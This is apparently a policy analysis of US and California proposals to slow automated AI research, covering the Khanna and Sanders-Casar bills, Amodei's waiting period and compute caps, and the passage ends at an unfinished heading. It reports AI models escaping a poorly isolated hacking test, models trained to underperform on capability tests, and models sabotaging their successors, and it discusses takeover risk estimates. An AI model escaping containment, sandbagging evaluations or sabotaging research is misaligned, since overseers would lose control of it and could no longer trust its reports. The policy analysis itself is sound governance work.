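Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would regulate more of what companies do than the Sanders-Casar bill and would leave more to an agency's judgement. According to a summary described by Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, it would ban recursively self-improving models and any model that alters its own central goals, its containment or its shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. A developer could therefore eventually get permission for automated AI research, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill would make the capability itself illegal.

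Under Khanna's plan, the agency would license the training and deployment of models and set standards for keeping tests isolated. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. METR's stay at Anthropic gives some idea of what these auditors could learn in a few months. Anthropic decided how much of METR's evidence the public could see, but the plan would not let companies control what auditors tell the government.

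Khanna's bill would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. He told CNBC he had based the bill on talks with safety nonprofits, including METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, not on what AI executives wanted. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported on September 29 that he was about to introduce it, but he does not appear to have done so by early December.

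Casar's short bill is still only an idea. In early November, a day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill with Sanders.

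| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Human Control Over AI Act | Casar's short bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would ban | Superintelligence and systems with any precursor characteristic | Models that improve themselves or change their own goals or controls | RSI |
| When restrictions would end | Never for superintelligence; the pause ends once a department has set rules | When safeguards exist and an agency approves | When people have "better control" |
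| Conduct that would be a crime | Intentional or reckless violations | Disabling safeguards, or knowingly deploying an unauthorised system | Not yet specified |
| Progress by early December 2026 | Introduced in September | Apparently not introduced | No published text |

### Would today's models be illegal?

Reason argues that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw models that frontier developers have already built. It cites the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both abilities that the bill would ban.

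A developer's lawyer could reasonably argue that current systems lack the first ability. The bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean the whole process, and people at the leading companies still choose most of the problems and judge the results. Courts give a statute's wording more weight than its sponsors' press releases, and they tend to read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. But the clause also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. Lawyers could argue for years about whether doubling the pace is enough and how much of the doubling AI caused.

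It would be much harder to argue that no current model can hack into computers, since OpenAI's models did so in July. One characteristic is enough to make a system illegal, so Reason is probably right that at least some of today's models would be illegal, even if it reads the research clause too broadly.

Some supporters might welcome that result. Sanders told reporters it would be irresponsible to let companies that are losing control "make these products even more advanced". But Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A law that made it a crime to possess the best current models would do far more than pause work on their successors. It could also apply to a student who downloaded an open-weight model with one of the banned abilities.

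According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might work for some capabilities. A developer could perhaps train a model to stop resisting shutdown without making it much worse at anything else. But AI research consists largely of programming, statistics and running experiments, so a model that could no longer repair a failed training run would probably also be worse at repairing a hospital's software.

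### The problem of defining a banned capability

Several items on the list seem to cover much more than intended. For example, a model that can bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive humans, an agent that saves new instructions for its own later use is arguably modifying its own functions, and almost any improvement in reasoning "could lead to" superintelligence.

The definition of superintelligence is also unsettled. The sponsors' early summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill they introduced three weeks later, as Stan describes it, covers only systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that on the day Sanders announced the legislation, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president said the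 model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning. Such a model might be illegal under the early wording but legal under the later one.

Reason also complains that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) once and never defines it. This is less serious than it sounds, because the ban depends on the first precursor characteristic, not that term. The omission would be much more serious in Casar's short bill, which would address only RSI. A broad definition would cover routine debugging with an older model, while a narrow one would cover only full RSI. The word "self" is also a problem when Claude writes code for a later version of Claude. The later version is a different model, so a lawyer could argue that no model has improved itself.

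Congress could instead use a numerical test. A regulator could give each model 100 research tasks, each of which would take a skilled person two days, and the law could ban any model that completed at least 60 without help. Developers would know the limit, but a model's score depends on its tools and on how long it may work. The same model might complete 50 tasks in an hour and 70 overnight. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test while keeping most of its ability. Officials would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them often.

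Developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it after training. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a developer that found a banned capability would therefore already have built a banned system, and its test results would be evidence against it. Liability for recklessness makes it risky to ignore clear warnings, but it also gives staff a reason not to look for any. A clause protecting developers that promptly report a banned capability and stop using the model would reduce this problem.

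Vagueness is a constitutional problem as well as a practical one, because a criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could not tell which crimes those were. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence seems at least as vague. A court might decide that the list of six characteristics solves the problem, but the list includes imprecise terms such as "deceive humans" and "greatly accelerate".

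*Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the campaigning site Resistbot, repeats a reply from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He points out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that it may be too late to act once anyone can prove a system is superintelligent. He is right that exact definitions are not always necessary. US courts have long imprisoned people under antitrust law for conspiracies "in restraint of trade", although judges had to work out what that meant. His argument supports giving a regulator power to decide borderline cases in advance, as Khanna proposes, more than it supports threatening an engineer with 20 years in prison before anyone has decided them.

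### Free speech

Developers might also argue that the First Amendment protects computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech, in a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs online. Governments can still regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function.

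A free speech challenge to a ban on running or selling a model would probably fail, because the bills target what AI systems do. A model's parameters are billions of numbers that people can't read, which makes them less like speech than a program a person has written. The challenge would be stronger if prosecutors treated publishing a research paper, or the source code for a better training method, as helping to "develop" a banned system. An explicit exception for publishing research would remove most of that risk, although some of those publications would help developers abroad build systems that are banned in the US.

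### A permanent ban in one country

Roll Call reports that some critics, including people in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Casar answered that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a fair reply to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address the objection that developers in other countries, especially China, would carry on. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards an international ban, but the American pause would not depend on the outcome.

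The objection to permanence is easier to answer, because Congress can repeal a permanent law. Supporters could also reasonably say that anyone who wants to build superintelligence should first have to persuade Congress. But a permanent ban would cause delay if researchers found a reliable way to control such systems, because developers would need a new Act of Congress, while under Khanna's bill they could apply to an agency.

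Even groups worried about superintelligence disagree about how strict the restrictions should be. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking the danger seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

### Prospects after the November 2026 elections

Like the AI LEAD Act, the Sanders-Casar bill will lapse in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The Associated Press described it as unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled both houses. Democrats won both in November and will take over in January, so they will be able to schedule hearings and votes.

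Passing a ban will still be difficult. Most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a ban would almost certainly need some Republican support. President Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds majority in each house. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the United States ahead of China, which is close to the opposite of the sponsors' view.

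Casar's short bill has the best chance of the three. It wouldn't create a cabinet department, which many Republicans would oppose on principle, and some of the populist right shares his concern. Sanders attended a conference on AI in September alongside Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. But without a regulator, the bill would have to define recursive self-improvement (RSI) precisely enough for prosecutors and courts to apply the definition on their own.

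The bills could matter even if none passes soon. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives see a superintelligence ban as a top priority for both Congress and potential Democratic presidential candidates. A president elected in 2028 after campaigning for a ban would at least not veto one.

### The July 2026 incident

If the Sanders-Casar bill had been law when OpenAI trained the models that escaped, the company could not legally have built them, because they could hack into computers and were almost certainly above the threshold for the pause. The bill would have prevented the incident if OpenAI had obeyed it. It would have done less to make the test itself safer. The new department would have to check models for hacking ability, so someone would still run tests like OpenAI's, and a model could escape from those too.

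The bill's precursor ban would also punish the wrong decision. It would make staff criminally liable for building or possessing the models, however securely they kept them, whereas OpenAI's worst mistakes were to isolate the test poorly and to continue after the June alert.

Khanna's bill addresses the incident better. Its ban on self-improvement would have been irrelevant, because OpenAI was testing the models' skill at cyberattacks, but its standards for test environments and air gaps are useful. An air gap physically separates a computer from outside networks, and a proper one would very probably have kept the models away from Hugging Face. Auditors working at OpenAI might also have learned, about a month before the alert, that models had been reaching the internet without permission.

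However, one of Khanna's criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable safeguards, according to the bill's summary. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. Without an exception for authorised tests, employees could go to prison for checking whether a model was dangerous.

The effect of Casar's bill would depend on how it defined recursive self-improvement (RSI). If it banned any model able to speed up AI research, it might have prohibited the models that escaped. If it banned only the use of AI to build a successor, OpenAI could still have run the same test on the same poorly isolated computers.

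## A waiting period before a new model may help build the next

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) needs a definition of RSI, and Casar's short bill doesn't have one yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that depends mainly on a date. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) calls for a law that would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. In the meantime, the company could keep using its older models for that research.

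The waiting period is one of five measures he wants in federal law. The others are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators (inspectors with roughly an employee's access) and the power to block models whose safety and security have not kept up with their capabilities.

### Why Amodei prefers a delay

Amodei thinks full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be dangerous and that no company should attempt it. But he is not alarmed that AI companies have for years used models to speed up the calculations on their chips and to write code that filters training data. A ban therefore has to define when such work becomes dangerous. A waiting period would bar engineers from using a newly finished model to make its successor more capable, but would let them use older models for any purpose.

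Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. But he thinks extra time has become useful. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of AI, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models. A waiting period gives people time to study a new model before it influences the next one.

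### Anthropic's 14-day experiment

Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before letting that model help improve its successors' capabilities. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the restriction does not apply to safety and security work. Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and the wait may get longer.

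Amodei concedes that 14 days is much less than he recommends for everyone. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes in *Today's AI safety posts*, he argues that the wait still prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one. That is true, but the model can start on day 15, and two weeks is not long to examine it.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect the models' weights from theft and improve their alignment. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. The announcement came weeks after Anthropic said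 it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, which METR had suspected it of crossing earlier.

### How much time a wait gains

Multiplying the length of the wait by the number of models gives a simple estimate of the time gained. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström does this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of Claude, and that no progress happens during the waits. A 14-day wait per generation would then delay the loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, a 60-day wait would delay it by 360 days and a 90-day wait by 540.

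Those figures for six generations are the most a wait could gain, because research continues while a company waits. The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four.

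An invented example shows why the gap is so large. Suppose a company has just finished a model that would make its research 1.5 times as fast. The next model would take 180 days to develop with the old model's help, or 120 days with the new one's. If the company must wait 60 days, it does a third of the work with the old model. The remaining two-thirds takes 80 days with the new one. The total is 140 days, so a 60-day wait has cost only 20 days. In general, if the new model makes research *r* times as fast, and the wait ends before the next model is finished,

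delay = wait × (1 − 1/*r*)

A wait delays the company by its full length only if the company can do nothing useful without the new model. If each wait caused a delay of one third of its length, then over six generations 60-day waits would add 120 days in total, and 14-day waits would add 28.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the AI Futures Project's model to measure the delay to superintelligence. They give the same explanation, that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

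| | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum over six generations | 84 days | 360 to 540 days |
| Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These estimates are rough. Lifland's are the middle values of wide ranges, and for the longer wait he generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If companies could use small improvements at once, the delay would be shorter. The estimates also depend on AI speeding up research as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects, which is faster than many forecasters predict.

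In September, Amodei said an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal would gain less time than that. In their results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 2.1 days. At that rate, gaining a year would take a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably need to be longer, because each day of a 14-day wait gains slightly more (2.6 days), which suggests diminishing returns. The AI Futures Project had suggested a nine-month wait in August, in *How to pace the US frontier*.

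In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delays dangerous capabilities even less, by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because the company's researchers can keep testing ideas during the six weeks and use them when training starts. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since Anthropic can lose customers from a delay that does little to postpone dangerous AI.

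### What counts as a new model

Companies save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it, and they often retrain it after release. Amodei's rule applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by improving in small steps.

Suppose the law counts a gain of five points on a capability index as significant, and a company's current model, which has completed its wait, scores 100. Its next three models score 103, 106 and 109. If the law compares each model with the one before, none of them has to wait. Comparing each with the last model that completed a wait solves this. The model that scores 106 is then six points ahead and has to wait.

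In one version of the rule, proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact weights of a checkpoint, and may use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. The developer can keep training in the meantime. A developer that filed a checkpoint every day would always do its research with a model at least as old as the waiting period. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

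The auditor can easily check dates and hashes, but someone still has to measure the model's capability, and the developer knows the most about that. Anthropic's commitment covers a model that "advances the frontier", and it is unclear whether this includes a new Claude that is better than the last one but worse than a model OpenAI has already released.

Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, a California bill, in December 2026. After any change to the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, significant or not, the largest developers would have to wait before using the model to automate frontier research. During the wait, they could still train it, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the length of the wait blank.

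Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they found serious loopholes. A company could do its research with a new model trained with slightly fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which might be better than the larger, older models the bill would let it use. It could also leave the research to a start-up, which could use the newest model without waiting and pass the results back later.

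If courts read SB 27 literally, retraining a model for an hour to correct a dangerous fault would restart the waiting period, because retraining changes the model's weights. The company would then have a reason to keep using the faulty copy for its research. An exception for safety repairs would help, but someone would have to decide which repairs qualified.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the waiting period only when the public can use the model. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument that releasing a model is less dangerous than letting it build its successor, so a company that won't risk the first shouldn't risk the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that this rule would create perverse incentives. Most obviously, a company in a hurry would release a model before its safeguards were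 ready. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and Patel's rule would penalise that caution by delaying the use of those models to help build their successors.

### Separating safety research from capability research

Amodei's proposal restricts work that improves capabilities, and Anthropic's experiment explicitly exempts safety work. This exemption makes sense because the purpose of waiting is to study the new model. But much research improves both safety and capabilities. Using a new model to find and correct faulty training rewards, like those OpenAI reported in August, would be safety work, and it would probably also make the next model more useful.

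The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capability research, partly because companies know far more about their own research. It suggests dropping the exception if companies abuse it. It also suggests making companies publish their safety research, including most of the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be funding discoveries that its competitors could use. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's most advanced methods, whose safety matters most, because publication would reveal them.

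Even without the exception, auditors would have to examine a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. This is easier than judging whether the research was dangerous, but it can still be hard. For example, a company that uses Claude to repair its data centre software might be making the software more reliable for customers or preparing it for the next training run.

### Too short, or too long to do alone

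Häggström says a 14-day wait is so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop. He also objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one unless competitors do too. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

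Amodei answers that careful companies can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Häggström's objection is strongest if Amodei is wrong about the risks. But a long wait by one company might postpone the danger very little. If OpenAI is a month behind Anthropic and doesn't wait, it will soon take the lead, and a company that never agreed to the rule will be the first to reach a dangerous capability. The best argument for acting alone is that it might persuade others. Lifland, who wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice.

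The opposite criticism is that any delay helps rivals, especially in China. According to Parekh, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If China didn't slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of a six-month lead but less than half of a twelve-month one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as limiting chip exports.

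The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese developers learn much of what they know by copying American models, so slower American progress would slow them too. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped. This estimate supports a wait of a few months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks researchers need to make the risk very small. He therefore thinks the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

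### Why companies want a law

Anthropic adopted a waiting period of 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. If every frontier developer had to wait 60 days, none would fall behind the others by waiting. But companies that agreed on this among themselves could break antitrust law, because an agreement to improve products more slowly closely resembles a cartel. Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade.

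A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would have to make a similar argument to defend an agreed waiting period.

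On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit may well fail. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than evidence that companies behaved alike, and several executives saying publicly that AI should slow down is not obviously an agreement. But a detailed private agreement on a 60-day wait would be much easier to challenge in court.

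Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that imposes the same wait on everyone avoids the antitrust problem, because companies can obey it without agreeing on anything with one another. Anthropic's 14-day period also avoids it, because the company chose that period alone.

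Amodei says that complying with such a law should not protect a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. However, he would hold companies responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". This is a negligence standard, whereas Weil and the Future of Life Institute want strict liability.

### The July 2026 incident

A waiting period would not have stopped OpenAI's test, because measuring how well a new model can carry out cyberattacks is the kind of work a company should do during the wait. If anything, the rule would make such tests more common, so it needs to be paired with standards for isolating them. A waiting period might have made staff less reluctant to interrupt the test after the June alert, because finishing early would not have let them use the models for research any sooner. Unlike a ban on AI-written code, it would have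 let OpenAI use its newest models to repair its security afterwards.

Amodei is mainly concerned about the next such escape. In September he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A delay of a few months would give companies more time to improve their test environments, if they used it for that.

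## Limits on the computing power used for AI research

A research compute cap limits how much computing power, or compute, a company may use for research. It applies whichever models the company uses, unlike a waiting period, which restricts the choice of models. The AI Futures Project proposed a cap in August 2026, soon after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research.

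### The proposed limits

In the August version, a frontier developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, most of which it would publish. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that do research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies used it all for capabilities instead. It would rise to 25% once the publication rules were working well.

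The government would measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and could tighten the limits if progress was still too fast. The project thinks auditors could catch models trained to do badly on these tests by retraining them on research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared. It also suggests a simpler rule as a stopgap. All compute would have to serve customers or sit idle, so nobody could train a frontier model.

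In November the project published a milder version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which estimates that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to arrange a more lasting slowdown. In their example of a company under a 20% limit, capability work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

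The definition of capability research is broad, covering training, generating and filtering data, experiments on algorithms, and the use of AI agents for any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts, so a company could not escape the cap by pointing to a safety benefit. But work such as correcting faulty training rewards might then have to compete for compute with making the next model smarter.

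### Why chips are easier to check than capabilities

A limit on computing power is easier to check than a ban on a capability, which depends on tests of a finished model and on vague terms such as "greatly accelerate". A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours to account for every two weeks. If it can account for only 30 million in its records, an auditor can see that 3.6 million are missing without having to judge any model's capabilities.

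Larsen and Dean would have companies log who ran each computing job, which chips it used and for how long. Companies would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check the figures.

Counting chip-hours shows how much compute a company used, but not what it used the compute for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the proposal's own website, estimates that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company with a 15% cap could use 21% undetected, which is 40% more research compute than the law allows. Under the August limits, it could use 11% instead of 5%, more than double. A very tight cap therefore needs much better auditing than a moderate one.

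### How much research would slow down

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and uses 60% of them for research. A new law cuts that share to 15%, a quarter of what it was. A rough estimate of the effect comes from the formula that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If people do all the research, labour stays the same and only compute falls. Research then runs at 0.25^0.45, or about 54%, of its old speed, and a year's work takes about 22 months.

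If AI does all the research, the AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments, so cutting a company's chips to a quarter also cuts its researchers to about a quarter. Research would then run at 25% of its old speed (0.25^0.55 × 0.25^0.45), and a year's work would take four years.

| Research share after the cut | Speed if people do the research | Speed if AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
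| 30% | 73% | 50% |
| 15% | 54% | 25% |
| 5% | 33% | 8% |

Today's companies are somewhere between the two columns. The formula is crude. The 5% row probably overstates the effect of the August proposal, because some of the compute for safety research would also improve capabilities. The project assumes that this would be equivalent to another 5% of compute. With 10% in total, research would run at 45% of its old speed if people did it and 17% if AI did.

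A cap therefore slows research most when AI does the work, which is when its supporters most want a slowdown. But if automated research is very fast, even a large slowdown may add little time. Cutting research to a quarter of its speed adds three years to a stage that would have taken one year, but only three months to one that would have taken a month.

### Caps compared with waiting periods

Two members of the project, elifland and romeo (2026), compare caps with waiting periods, which they call "deployment lags", in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They consider caps "similarly good or slightly better", though they say they may well change their minds. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more long-term benefits. If one were much easier to pass, they would support that one.

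A waiting period has some advantages over a cap. It delays the point at which a model can sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public probably also gets to use a model before it helps build the next one. Because a waiting period has little effect unless AI is speeding up research a lot, people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to oppose it.

Both rules depend on knowing what a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland et al., 2026) points out that a company could evade a waiting period by running its newest model on unmonitored chips. California's SB 27 would impose both a cap and a waiting period from April 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, both would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and have trained a model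 using more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Why not limit the risk directly?

The AI Futures Project thinks the best system, if governments could run it well, would limit risk instead of compute. Each company would make a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that its plans are safe enough. Independent assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the risk, and the company would have to keep it below a set level.

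The project prefers this in principle because most of the delay from a fixed cap comes early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. A company that caught its model trying to sabotage the next one should also withdraw the model, and a cap wouldn't require that.

The system would need skilled assessors who could resist company pressure. It might reward low risk this month over research with later benefits. A hostile government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, while a cap applies equally to every frontier developer. The project would therefore start with simpler rules and move to safety cases as assessors became ready.

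Its example shows that the level would be hard to set. The project supposes that automating research at full speed carries a 75% chance of an AI takeover, and that safety cases could reduce this to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. If the three risks are independent, a constant 1% a month adds up to about 42% over 18 months but 60% over 30 months. A company that took longer without becoming safer would stay within the monthly limit while the total risk grew.

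### Setting thresholds before restricting anything

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Fist and Khan work, would not restrict research yet. In its August 2026 report, IFP takes the risks seriously but does not argue that current automation justifies a slowdown, which could delay new medicines and economic growth. It wants officials to decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what point. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety research, strengthening society's defences or finding new uses for existing AI.

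IFP gives examples of possible thresholds without endorsing any of them. They include an AI finding an efficient way to break widely used encryption, capabilities improving at a set rate, and misaligned models causing a set amount of harm.

Most of its 23 recommendations concern other matters, such as chip exports and electricity. Four bear directly on automated research:

- Companies should publish more about it, including how they divide their compute and how often people review AI's work.
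- Congress should require companies to report dangerous incidents, including those involving models used only in-house, and should protect whistleblowers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI, should get at least $84 million a year and be able to place staff inside frontier developers.
- The center should write the guidelines that contain the thresholds.

Another six recommendations would develop technology for checking how companies and countries use their chips.

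The plan would have few downsides if fully automated research turns out to be distant or harmless. But crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources, so officials might still be debating while AI ran the research. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests automatic triggers, which would avoid that delay. IFP would also leave it to companies to decide whether to publish their compute figures, and a company would have less reason to publish the more it had to hide.

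IFP reported in August that independent tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, but in November METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. This makes it more urgent to agree on thresholds, though it doesn't show where they should be set.

### Calling research customer use

Under a cap, a developer would be tempted to pass research off as customer use. For example, it could let a start-up use its model to write and grade training problems, then buy the results, and appear only to be serving a customer. The AI Futures Project's August version would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. The November version counts customer use towards the cap if it feeds back into training, which is less drastic but requires someone to trace the data.

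To catch mislabelled research inside the company, Dean and Larsen would have it publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capability research. An auditor could choose them at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If 10% of that compute were really going to capability research, the chance of picking at least one such project would be

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

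If the figure were only 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report and 84% over three. Random checks would therefore find even modest cheating fairly soon, if readers recognised it. Recognising it is the harder part, because a company can describe an experiment on a better training method as a study of how models learn. The checks also cannot find research on chips missing from the log.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a separate limit on the size of any one training run, because a huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. It also warns that a company could split into several firms, each with its own allowance, so regulators would have to count related firms together.

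### Better algorithms and more chips

Companies keep finding ways to get more from each chip. IFP says the efficiency of pretraining may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that pace, a company would make up for a fourfold cut in training compute in about seven months. It would probably take longer under a cap, because companies find many of these improvements through experiments that the cap would also restrict.

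A cap set as a percentage also loosens as the company buys more chips. If its stock doubles every year, 15% of it in two years will be as many chips as 60% today, so the company in the earlier example would be back to its old amount of research compute without breaking any rule. The percentage would have to fall over time, or the law could set an absolute limit. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favours an absolute limit, with a rising tax on research compute just below it and a larger allowance for companies with an approved safety case.

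Slower growth in compute can slow AI progress considerably while people still do most of the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that if compute grows half as fast, so do time horizons, the length of task that models can complete. But the derivation assumes that AI cannot keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, and supporters of a cap fear that it can.

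### A sudden jump when the cap ends

The chips that a cap reserves for customers would be available for research as soon as the cap ended. A company that went from using 15% of its computing power for research back to 60% would quadruple its research compute. If AI did the research, the formula implies that the research would also go four times as fast.

According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a restriction on training compute causes rapid progress later only if two conditions hold: the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. A cap on research compute leaves less to catch up on than a pause in large training runs, because it also slows the discovery of better algorithms. But chips would keep improving, and companies could use the time to prepare training data.

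Raising the cap by a few percentage points at a time would reduce the jump but not remove the temptation to cheat beforehand, which grows with the size of the possible jump.

### What a cap would cost

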